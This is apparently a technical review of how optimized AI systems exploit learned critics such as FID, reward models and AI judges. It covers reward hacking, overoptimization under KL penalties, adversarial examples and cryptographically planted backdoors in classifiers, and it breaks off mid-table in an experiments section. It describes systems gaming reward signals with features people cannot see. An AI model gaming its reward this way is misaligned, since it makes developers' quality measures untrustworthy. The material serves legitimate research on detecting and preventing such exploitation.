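# Learned Critics Exploited Through Features Humans Cannot See

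## What a learned critic is and what it means to exploit one

A learned critic is a model trained on data to score another system's outputs, such as images, translations, or answers to questions. Developers then change that system, called the optimized system, so that its outputs score higher. This is now a standard way to build AI models, and it works as long as a higher score means a better output.

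A better score does not always mean better images. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) took 250,000 faces from the image generator StyleGAN2 and selected 50,000 of them, without altering any, to lower the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual score for such generators, on which lower is better. The FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, a gain that would normally count as a breakthrough, but the selected faces did not look clearly better than a random sample.

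The explanation lies in how FID works. It passes real and generated images through Inception-V3, a network that learned to sort photographs into the object categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Each image comes out as 2,048 numbers. FID then takes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those numbers for the real images ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$), and computes a distance:

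$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

ImageNet has no category for a person or a face. On portraits the numbers therefore depend largely on things around the face, such as seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards, and selecting images with the right mix of these lowers the distance whatever the faces look like. Exploiting a critic means raising the score in this way, through a pattern that carries little or none of the quality the developers wanted. Much of the literature calls this reward hacking, and it requires no intention by the system.

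### What each kind of critic learns from

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains an image generator together with a discriminator, a critic that learns to tell the generator's images from real ones. Each training image is labeled by its source, so nobody has to rate the images. In some GANs, the discriminator builds on a network already trained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that the generator then picks up information about ImageNet's categories, which makes its FID better than its image quality warrants.

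A reward model learns from people's choices. In the recipe that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. One of their examples has a user asking who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma; another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the second answer won. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training adjusts that number so that it predicts the choices:

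$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A lead of 2 points thus corresponds to an 88% chance of winning. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score has no meaning on its own. The label also doesn't record why an answer won. The Ramaphosa answer was more accurate than the other answer, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the reward model can't learn from this comparison alone which of the three differences mattered.

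An AI judge is a language or vision-language model that developers prompt or train to grade or compare outputs. Its standards come from its general training data, any preference data its makers used, and the instructions in the prompt. Judges are cheaper than human annotators, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the system is then optimized toward one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots.

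Most learned quality metrics predict human ratings. *Do Underwater Image Quality Metrics Agree with Human Perception?* (Singh, Rajput and Vishwakarma, 2026) compares metrics for underwater photography, which learn from the scores viewers gave to enhanced photographs. FID is an exception because its network learned object categories without any quality ratings. Some metrics score an output alone, while others compare it with a reference. VMAF, for example, compares a processed video frame with the original.

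### Three ways to optimize against a critic

The most direct method follows the critic's gradient, which gives, for every pixel, the direction and rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Kuznetsov, Aistov and Koroteev (2025), in *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations*, did this to VMAF. They looked for a change $\delta$ to an image $R$ that raises the score while moving no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$ brightness levels, and repeated one update 50 to 150 times:

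$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha \nabla_\delta \text{VMAF}(R, R + \delta),\ -\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon\big)$$

Each pass changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the critic's score, with the step size set by $\alpha$, and then brings any pixel that has moved too far back within the limit. The method needs the critic's weights in a form that lets software compute gradients, so Kuznetsov and colleagues used a version of VMAF written for that purpose. GAN training uses the same kind of gradient but carries it through the image to the generator's weights, so every later output changes too.

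Reinforcement learning can do without the critic's weights. The system produces outputs, the critic returns a number for each, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The critic can sit behind a paid interface, as many AI judges do. This suits text, because nobody can nudge a word by a hundredth of a unit the way one nudges a pixel. Developers need a great many scores, and they need control of the optimized system's own weights. For language models the usual objective, in Liu and colleagues' notation, is to find the system $\pi$ that maximizes

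$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the probabilities that $\pi$ assigns to answers move away from those of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets its weight. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is imperfect, and a system trained without it will tend to find answers that the reward model scores incorrectly.

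The third method, picking the best of many samples, changes no weights. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro produce 128 translations of each passage and kept the one that a learned metric scored highest. A variant uses the metric to compare each candidate with all the others and keeps the one that agrees best with the rest on average. The method needs only finished outputs and a score for each. It can select only from what the generator would have produced anyway, which limits the damage, but the 250,000 faces show that selection alone can be enough to exploit a critic.

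Researchers also run a slow version of this search by hand when they keep whichever methods score best on a critic, even if no method is trained against it. *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewers' demand for better benchmark numbers has turned image metrics from diagnostic tools into research objectives.

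### Adversarial examples

The idea that a tiny change can move a model's output a long way became prominent through work on image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would produce a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\text{minimize } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0, 1]^m$$

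Here $f$ is the classifier and $x$ the image, a list of $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1. They solved the problem approximately and succeeded on every image they tried. In one set of illustrations, the network AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich, although the pixels changed on average by less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. They named such inputs adversarial examples.

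The effect depends on the direction of the change, not just its size. When random noise made handwritten digits hardly readable, about half were still classified correctly, but adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large left none correctly classified. The directions that cause errors were partly shared between models. Digits altered to mislead one network also misled others trained separately, a phenomenon known as transfer, with error rates on those networks ranging from 2% to 87%.

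A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* of why the changes can be so small. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, $w^\top x$. If every pixel value changes by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, the effects all increase the total. It grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ now stands for the average size of a weight.

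A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average weight is 0.01, moving each value by one brightness step, 1/255, shifts the total by 5.9. Were the weights all of that size, random steps would mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to hold, and turned it into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

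$$\eta = \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$J$ is the classifier's error on image $x$ with true label $y$, $\theta$ is the classifier's weights, and $\eta$ is the change added to the image. A change the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image was enough to alter the label the network GoogLeNet gave a photograph.

The same method works on a critic if it optimizes the critic's score instead of the classification error. With a classifier, everyone can agree that the photograph still shows the same object, so the new label is plainly wrong. But when a quality score rises, the quality may really have improved, and we can't tell from the score alone whether it has.

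### Held-out evaluators and overoptimization

Determining whether a critic has been exploited requires a held-out evaluator, which can be a human panel, a stronger model or an exact check, as long as it plays no part in the optimization. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) shows the usual arrangement for image generators. The training reward came from software that reads the text in a generated image and compares it with the prompt, and three other automatic evaluators were used only at test time. The human check covered only 30 prompts, and one of the paper's authors judged them.

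A held-out evaluator has to be trained differently from the critic, partly because critics with similar training can share a weakness, so an exploit of one can transfer to the other. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recomputed the distance for their selected faces with another network trained on ImageNet, it still fell by 37%, compared with 4% for CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. Kovacs and colleagues found the same problem in translation, where other learned metrics showed gains for the selected translations that human raters generally did not find.

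With a sound evaluator, one can track both the critic's score and what the developers actually want during optimization. Wang and colleagues write these as $\tilde{r}$ and $r^\star$. The two tend to rise together early on. Under stronger optimization, the system moves towards unusual outputs that the critic rarely or never saw in training, where $\tilde{r}$ can climb while $r^\star$ drops. This stage is overoptimization, an instance of Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The selected faces are a milder case, in which the score improved and quality stayed about the same.

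Real curves are often less clean. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), which tunes an image generator, the held-out score rose with the training reward at first, then stalled or fell. By then, the training reward had also flattened or begun to fluctuate. The held-out score was another learned metric, so it could have been wrong too.

### Three senses of "invisible"

People can miss the pattern behind a score for different reasons. One is that the signal is imperceptible, meaning that the senses cannot detect it in a single output. For example, Kuznetsov and colleagues found that changing each pixel in a video frame by at most one brightness level can raise its VMAF score by up to 10 points. High-quality images normally score 85 to 95.

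An unrecognized signal is visible, but people do not identify it as the cause of the score. The reward model in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* tended to score images higher when they contained people, and the generator began to add human figures that were not in the prompts. Viewers can see these figures but, without other evidence, have no reason to connect them with the reward.

An aggregate-only signal shows up only when someone compares many outputs, each of which looks normal. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins in their metaphors after one training reward favoured such language. One "little goblin" in an answer is harmless. The habit showed in word counts, and "goblin" was included in the first count only because a safety researcher had noticed a few and asked for it. The selected faces are a purer case, because only the mix of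 faces changed.

The evidence for the three kinds of signal differs greatly. Imperceptible signals are easy to produce by following a gradient on a fixed image, and Singh and colleagues succeeded with this method against all five metrics they attacked. But they did not show the altered photographs to viewers, and Kuznetsov and colleagues called their changes hardly perceptible based only on their own viewing. A successful attack also does not show that ordinary training would produce the same signals. Ordinary training often produces unrecognized signals, such as answer length and flattery in language models and over-sharpening in image processing. Aggregate-only signals are the hardest to survey because someone must first guess what to count.

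A discriminator's labels come from the source of each image, so they don't depend on what people can see. The labels for reward models and most quality metrics do, because people supplied them and could only judge what they perceived. Critics trained on these judgements can still respond to imperceptible signals, because a pattern that nobody noticed can correlate with the labels, and training uses any signal that helps to predict them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) make this argument about classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

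## Theory: when optimization favours signals people cannot see

The claim that a critic can learn patterns nobody noticed has an exact form in the work of Ilyas and colleagues. They call any function $f$ that turns an input into a number a feature. How furry an image looks would be one. They rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, and give every input a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label at least that strongly:

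$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \geq \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that an adversary may make to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma$$

$\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes, for example those that change no pixel by more than a few brightness levels. A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. These definitions depend on people only through the choice of $\Delta(x)$, which is left to whoever applies them.

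Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels. Each pixel is on average 0.02 units brighter than normal in good images and 0.02 units darker in bad ones, while random variation has a standard deviation of 1. A viewer can learn almost nothing from one pixel. But the sum of all the pixels, divided by 100, averages $+2$ for good images and $-2$ for bad ones, again with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. If an adversary moves every pixel by 0.04 in the wrong direction, a twenty-fifth of the standard deviation, the averages swap and accuracy drops to 2.3%.

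### Why ordinary training ignores the difference

A classifier in this framework adds up its features with weights $w_f$ and a constant $c$. The simplest training loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[y \cdot \Big(c + \sum_f w_f\, f(x)\Big)\Big]$$

A small increase in $w_f$ lowers this loss in proportion to $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)]$, the feature's usefulness. $\Delta(x)$ does not appear in this expression, so training favours two equally useful features equally, even if a tiny change to the input can reverse one of them. Robust training replaces the loss on each input with the loss after the worst allowed change. Relying on a feature that an adversary can reverse then raises the loss, but only for changes that developers thought to include.

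Reward models behave the same way. Liu and colleagues show that when the score is a weighted sum of features, training amounts to logistic regression on the difference in features between the chosen and rejected answers.

The definitions have gaps, some of which Ilyas and colleagues point out. A mixture of a robust feature and a useless, fragile one can count as useful and non-robust, which is not what the term is meant to describe. But their experiments on image datasets rule out that explanation for the features they found. In addition, some adversarial examples exploit no useful feature.

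Calling a feature useful also means only that it correlates with the label in natural data. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether predictive features that people cannot perceive are real properties of things or artifacts, like lens flares, which can also help prediction. A critic may rely on a feature that reliably predicts good images but does not improve an image when a generator adds it.

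### The two-Gaussian model

To find out where the fragility comes from, Ilyas and colleagues solve a small problem exactly. Labels are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the inputs for each label form a Gaussian cloud:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y \cdot \mu_*, \Sigma_*)$$

The clouds have opposite centres, $\mu_*$ and $-\mu_*$, and the same covariance $\Sigma_*$, which describes how widely the data spread in each direction. The maximum-likelihood classifier predicts the sign of $x^\top \Sigma_*^{-1} \mu_*$. Because of the inverse, it in effect measures distance relative to the data's spread. It is therefore most sensitive in directions where the data hardly vary, since even a small displacement there is strong evidence about the label.

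The adversary pays for changes in ordinary straight-line distance, which stands in for what a person would notice. Where the data are narrow, a step can be short by the adversary's measure and long by the classifier's. The vulnerability comes from this mismatch. If $C$ is the price the adversary pays for distance and $d$ the number of dimensions, the attack adds

$$\text{tr}\Big[\big(I + (C\,\Sigma_* - I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big] - d$$

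to the loss. For a given total variance the sum is smallest when the data spread equally in all directions, so that the two measures agree up to scale. In two dimensions with $C = 2$ and a total variance of 2, an even split gives 6. Variances of 1.4 and 0.6 give 36.4, of which 35 comes from the narrow direction.

In this model, robust training leaves the centres unchanged and blends the covariance with the identity matrix, giving the identity more weight as the allowed change grows. This makes the classifier less sensitive in the directions where the data varies little, but it also loses some accuracy on ordinary data.

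How well this applies to people depends on how distance is measured, and straight-line distance between pixel values is a crude substitute for how similar two images look to people. Shifting a detailed photograph one pixel to the left produces a large distance by that measure, but hardly anyone would notice the change.

### A critic with two features

An optimized system is not an adversary looking for the smallest change that flips a label. It moves towards whatever raises the score most for its cost. Take a critic whose score rises by $a v + b u$, where $v$ is the change in a visible feature, such as sharpness, and $u$ the change in one that people cannot see. Let the cost of the change be

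$$\frac{v^2}{2k_v} + \frac{u^2}{2k_u}$$

so that a large $k$ means a feature is cheap to move. Setting the derivatives of score minus cost to zero gives $v = a k_v$ and $u = b k_u$. The visible feature therefore adds $a^2 k_v$ to the score, and the invisible one adds $b^2 k_u$.

With $a = 1$, $b = 0.1$, $k_v = 1$ and $k_u = 1000$, the critic gives the invisible feature a tenth of the weight. The optimum is $v = 1$ and $u = 100$, and the two gains are 1 and 10, so about 91% of the improvement in score is invisible. The invisible part is the larger one whenever

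$$\frac{k_u}{k_v} > \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^2$$

With these weights, $u$ needs to be only a little over 100 times cheaper to move than $v$.

When developers strengthen a penalty by multiplying all of it by a constant, both gains shrink by the same factor and the share stays at 91%. In this model, then, the drift starts with the first step of optimization, while visible improvements are still available.

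If quality depends on $v$ alone, it still rises by 1, and the score overstates the improvement elevenfold. If each unit of $u$ does harm $h$, quality changes by $1 - 100h$, which is negative once $h$ exceeds 0.01. When the total cost is fixed, even a harmless $u$ limits the visible feature, which receives one eleventh of that total and reaches only 30% of the level it would reach if the critic ignored $u$.

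Economists know this as the multi-task problem. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the result to AI systems and define a distortion index for each aspect of quality that the critic scores:

$$D_i = \lambda\, \frac{r_i}{w_i} + (1 - \lambda)$$

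Here $r_i$ is the critic's weight on aspect $i$, $w_i$ is the weight developers would give it, and $\lambda$ is how strongly the critic's signal drives behaviour. A higher index means the system favours that aspect more than developers would. An invisible feature that developers barely value has a very small $w_i$ and therefore a very large index.

Wang and Huang point out that software can compute $r_i$ from a differentiable reward model before deployment, which would give developers a warning. But the weights $w_i$ have to come from experts or user studies, and researchers can't ask users about a feature they haven't identified.

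Similar algebra appears in research on strategic classification, where people adjust their applications to satisfy an automated rule. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) separates features that reflect true improvement from those that involve only gaming. With a quadratic cost, as in *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025), an applicant's best response to a linear score generally spreads over several features. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) assumes that cost grows in proportion to the change, so all movement goes into the single feature that raises the score most per unit of cost. If a unit of $u$ cost a thousandth as much as a unit of $v$ in the example above, the same total cost would add 1 point through $v$ or 100 through $u$, and the visible feature wouldn't improve at all. The 91% figure therefore depends on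 the form of the cost function.

### Why large inputs make invisible changes cheap

The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues suggests why $k_u$ might be so large. Suppose the cost is half the sum of the squared pixel changes, and a feature adds up $n$ pixel values, each with a plus or minus sign. The cheapest way to move the feature by $u$ is to move every pixel by $u/n$, which costs

$$\frac{n}{2}\left(\frac{u}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{u^2}{2n}$$

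so $k_u = n$. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a feature spread over all 150,528 values has a $k$ of 150,528. One that depends on 150 of them has a $k$ of 150, about a thousand times less. Goodfellow and colleagues speak of "accidental steganography", because a linear model responds to the signal that best matches its weights even when other signals in the image are much stronger.

This calculation treats every pattern of pixel changes as equally visible, but people readily notice some patterns, such as a whole image getting brighter. The features that are easy to exploit without people noticing are spread over many pixels in patterns that the eye doesn't add up.

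The critic's misalignment with the truth matters, as does size. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) considers a linear classifier and a linear rule that gives the true labels. If the angle between their weight vectors is large, adversarial examples exist even for inputs that lie further from the classifier's boundary than from the true boundary.

Real networks are less linear than the argument assumes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports an exact method for finding the points along a straight line of inputs where a network switches from one linear piece to another. An image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the adversarial direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. The linear sum still explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up, but it poorly describes how a deep network behaves as the input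 changes.

A newer explanation doesn't depend on linearity. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) generated images that a network assigned to a given class with more than 90% confidence. They estimated that, for a standard network and small images of 3,072 values, these images vary in about 3,060 independent directions, while photographs of a single class vary in only 10 to 20. A set that extends in almost every dimension passes close to every point, so any image has a near neighbour that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence. In a simplified calculation with ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random image to the set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the set grew from a few dimensions to all of them.

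Salvatore and colleagues found the same in CLIP, which is a natural critic because it scores how well an image matches a caption. Photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple caption. Starting from random noise and following the gradient, they produced images that scored at least 0.6 and still looked like noise. A caption of random letters worked as well as a real one.

Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better accepted a lower-dimensional set of images, though this is a correlation. Even the most resistant networks, at around 250 dimensions, remained far from natural photographs. These experiments show that a critic can give high scores to many outputs that no person would accept. They don't show that exploits have to be invisible, because anyone can see that a noise image is not a bedroom.

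### What changes when the output is text

A reader can see every word of a text. In text, the closest equivalent to adversarial noise is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a search program has found, and such strings incur a large KL penalty.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for strings that the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha scores highly. They then calculated what would happen if the starting model, Llama 2-chat, were changed to return the best string 1% of the time and otherwise answer as before. Its average score would rise by only 0.026 points, but its KL divergence from the original model would be 13.35 nats. The divergence is large even at 1% use because the original model assigns the string a log-probability of about $-1{,}340$.

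Cheaper routes exist. The best possible system under a KL penalty has a known form, from which *GARDO* (2025) derives how much likelier one output becomes than another. Let the odds be the first output's probability divided by the second's, $\Delta$ the first output's lead in the critic's score, and $\tau$ the weight of the penalty. Then

$$\text{odds under the best system} = \text{odds under the starting model} \times e^{\Delta/\tau}$$

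If the starting model produces both outputs equally often, their relative probability after optimisation depends only on the critic's scores. With $\tau = 0.1$, an output that scores one point higher becomes about 22,000 times more likely than the other. The penalty depends on how unusual an output is for the starting model, not on whether people can perceive the difference.

Small shifts in frequency add very little KL divergence. If a harmless word goes from appearing in one answer in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and nothing else changes, the divergence is about 0.0014 nats, although the word is now ten times as common. Each answer still reads normally, so this would be an aggregate-only signal. In text, theory thus gives more reason to expect unrecognized and aggregate-only signals than imperceptible ones.

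The two-feature model covers this case if $k$ now stands for the variance of a feature in the starting model's outputs. If the feature is Gaussian, shifting its average by $u$ uses exactly $u^2/2k$ nats of KL divergence, so the same shift uses less when the feature already varies a lot. In the example, the visible feature moves by one standard deviation and the invisible one by about three. Anyone who thinks to measure the invisible feature can easily find that shift.

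This partly reverses what happens with adversarial examples. When the limit is on straight-line distance, the fragile directions are those in which the data hardly vary. A KL penalty strongly penalises shifts in exactly those directions, but it protects much less against shifts in directions where the data ordinarily vary.

### When a KL penalty helps and when it fails

How well a KL penalty works also depends on how large the critic's errors can get. Kwa and colleagues write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the critic's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential:

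$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

They prove that if errors make the score heavy-tailed under the starting model while quality is light-tailed, some systems reach an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from that model arbitrarily close to zero. The outputs of these systems are no better than the starting model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

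Such a system produces enormous errors very rarely. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$ under the starting model, and the system raises this chance to $1/t$. Its average score goes up by at least a point, however large $t$ is. The KL divergence is about 0.013 nats for $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.00003 nats for $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. If the chance under the starting model is $e^{-t}$ instead, raising it to $1/t$ gives a divergence of about 1 nat at either threshold, and the penalty works as intended.

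A penalty based on the $\chi^2$ divergence can close this loophole. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), which studies robot planners that exploit learned rewards, credits Huang and colleagues with showing that this penalty gives guarantees that KL cannot. The $\chi^2$ divergence squares the ratio between new and old probabilities, so it rises sharply when very rare outputs become more common. In the example with $1/t^3$, the divergence is about 1,000 for $t = 1{,}000$ and keeps growing with $t$.

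By contrast, Kwa and colleagues find that when quality and error are independent and light-tailed, quality rises without limit as developers weaken the penalty, provided quality has no upper bound. This result can fail without independence. Suppose the critic's errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only among medium-quality outputs. The highest scores then go to medium-quality outputs with large errors, and quality stops improving however high the score climbs.

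In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguished a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They attributed the difference to the tail of the error distribution. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption, used in earlier proofs, that quality and error are independent. If the two are jointly Gaussian and quality varies more than error, selecting for higher scores keeps improving quality. For example, if they are uncorrelated and quality has twice the variance of error, each extra point of score brings an average gain of two thirds of a point in quality. But as selection gets stricter, the correlation between score and quality among the selected outputs shrinks towards zero, so the critic becomes less able to rank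 the best ones.

The outcome is worse in their other case, where the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where quality is lowest. As the score threshold $m$ rises, quality falls towards its minimum in proportion to $1/m^{s-1}$. It falls faster when $s$ is larger, even though a larger $s$ means a thinner tail, which one would expect to help. Doubling the threshold cuts quality to a quarter if $s = 3$ and to a sixteenth if $s = 5$. Predicting the effect on quality therefore requires knowing which outputs have the large errors, as well as how heavy the tail is.

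Evidence about the tails of real reward models is limited. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and used one of them, Starling, to score 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores looked roughly normal for the generated text but were harder to classify for the random tokens. This suggests light tails, but they measured scores, not errors, and sampling gives little information about the far extremes that optimization might reach. They also think independence fails in practice, which would explain why overoptimization occurs even though the tails look light.

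Guarantees for learning with a KL penalty depend on similar conditions. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves bounds for a reward model that is somewhat wrong everywhere, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves the heavy-tailed case open.

### Flaws that someone plants on purpose

The critic's errors discussed so far were accidents of training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied what a dishonest supplier could hide deliberately. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The classifier does well on the bank's test data, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few digits. The proofs concern classifiers, which include critics that accept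 or reject outputs.

In this work, "undetectable" means that no efficient (polynomial-time) algorithm can tell the altered classifier from an honest one. The strength of the result depends on what the tester is allowed to see.

If the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, the supplier can hide a flaw in any classifier. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The supplier adds a hidden check for a digital signature, and any input with a valid signature produces the outcome the supplier wants. Without the signing key, the tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. Someone who reads the program might still notice the check.

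The other construction cannot be detected even by fully inspecting the weights and training data, but it covers only simple networks with one hidden layer of random features. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. A version for another type of small network assumes that sparse PCA, the task of finding a hidden direction that involves only a few of many variables, is hard. The supplier runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

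Ordinary training has no supplier who designs a trigger and keeps a key. The signature construction would also stop an optimized system from exploiting the flaw by accident, because a search that is infeasible for a tester is equally infeasible for reinforcement learning. Anyone with the gradient, however, can search for naturally occurring adversarial examples. The theorem is therefore a warning about critics from untrusted suppliers, but it is not evidence that drift towards invisible signals is common.

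Goldwasser and colleagues note that random spot-checks will miss behaviour that appears only on very rare inputs, which limits what human checks can catch. As a partial remedy that doesn't require finding the flaw, they suggest averaging the classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an input, so that changes much smaller than the noise lose their effect. But a supplier who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

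### Conditions for drift and the limits of theory

In the two-feature model, if a critic gives some weight to a feature people cannot see, how strongly optimization favours that feature depends on how easily it can be changed compared with visible ones. When the only penalty is a pixel limit, following the gradient through an image should favour patterns spread over many pixels. Under a KL penalty, features that already vary freely in the starting model's outputs should drift first. Quality should fall when the exploited feature does harm, when it uses up a limited budget, or when the critic makes its largest errors on poor outputs.

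These predictions are hard to quantify for a particular system. Nobody can list every feature that a deep network responds to, and $k_u$ depends on a measure of human visibility that pixel distance only approximates. An average error rate doesn't help much either because, as Liu and colleagues explain, a reward model can be accurate on average over its comparison data and still fail where optimization concentrates. They list as an open problem the conditions under which optimizing such a model stays safe.

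Training also won't necessarily find an exploit that exists. Kwa and colleagues stress that their worthless high-scoring systems are only one family among many that score well, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. The geometry is also unsettled for language. Salvatore and colleagues expect that very many gibberish sequences lead a language model to any given next word, but leave the measurement to future work.

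## Experiments on image classifiers

Image classifiers allow a direct test of whether ordinary training picks up features people cannot see. Every photograph has a known label, and researchers can rebuild the training data to find out what a network learns from it. Ilyas and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, and with restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine classes such as dog, bird and insect.

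### Filtering fragile features out of the data

They first tried to build a training set in which only robust features predict the label. Nobody can delete a feature from a photograph directly, so they used a robust classifier as a filter. They trained this classifier, a common image network called ResNet-50, by adversarial training. This is a form of robust training in which a short search approximates the worst allowed change to each image. For CIFAR-10, they limited the change to a straight-line distance of 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, moves each one by about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps.

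Next they paired each training image $x$ with another training image, drawn at random whatever its class. They changed the pixels of this starting image by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, until the robust network's last internal layer $g$ responded to it much as it did to $x$:

$$\min_{x_r} \lVert g(x_r) - g(x) \rVert_2$$

The result, $x_r$, went into the "robustified" set with the label of $x$. Because the starting image was unrelated to that label, features that the robust network ignores should not predict the label in the new set.

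They then trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way. The table shows its accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test images, both without an attack and under attacks of two sizes.

| Training | No attack | Attack of 0.25 | Attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
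| Ordinary, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Training on the robustified images made a network somewhat resistant to adversarial attacks, even without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues made control images the same way but used an ordinary network as the filter. Training on these gave no such resistance, so the rebuilding procedure alone does not produce it. The results were the same with other architectures, which rules out that the images merely encode the first network's weights.

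The resistance is weaker than it first appeared. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment with attacks that could change every pixel value by a fixed number of brightness steps. Accuracy was 42.2% under attacks of 3 steps and 2.0% under attacks of 8 steps, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network under attacks of 8 steps. When they then used the new network as the filter, the rebuilt images still looked like their starting images, as they do with an ordinary network. The new network had apparently gone back to fragile features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), which they cite in support, argues that robust and non-robust features are entangled. If so, cleaning the training data does not reliably produce a robust critic.

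### Training on labels that look wrong

The other dataset keeps the fragile features and makes the visible ones useless or misleading. Ilyas and colleagues took a training image, chose a target class $t$, and altered the image over 100 gradient steps to push an ordinary classifier towards $t$. On CIFAR-10 they again kept the total change within 0.5. They then labeled the altered image $t$. To a person, the dataset looks like normal photographs with wrong labels, because only the tiny perturbations link each image to its label.

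In one version, the researchers drew $t$ at random. In the other, they gave every class the label of the next class in the list. They trained new networks on each version and tested them on normal photographs with correct labels.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
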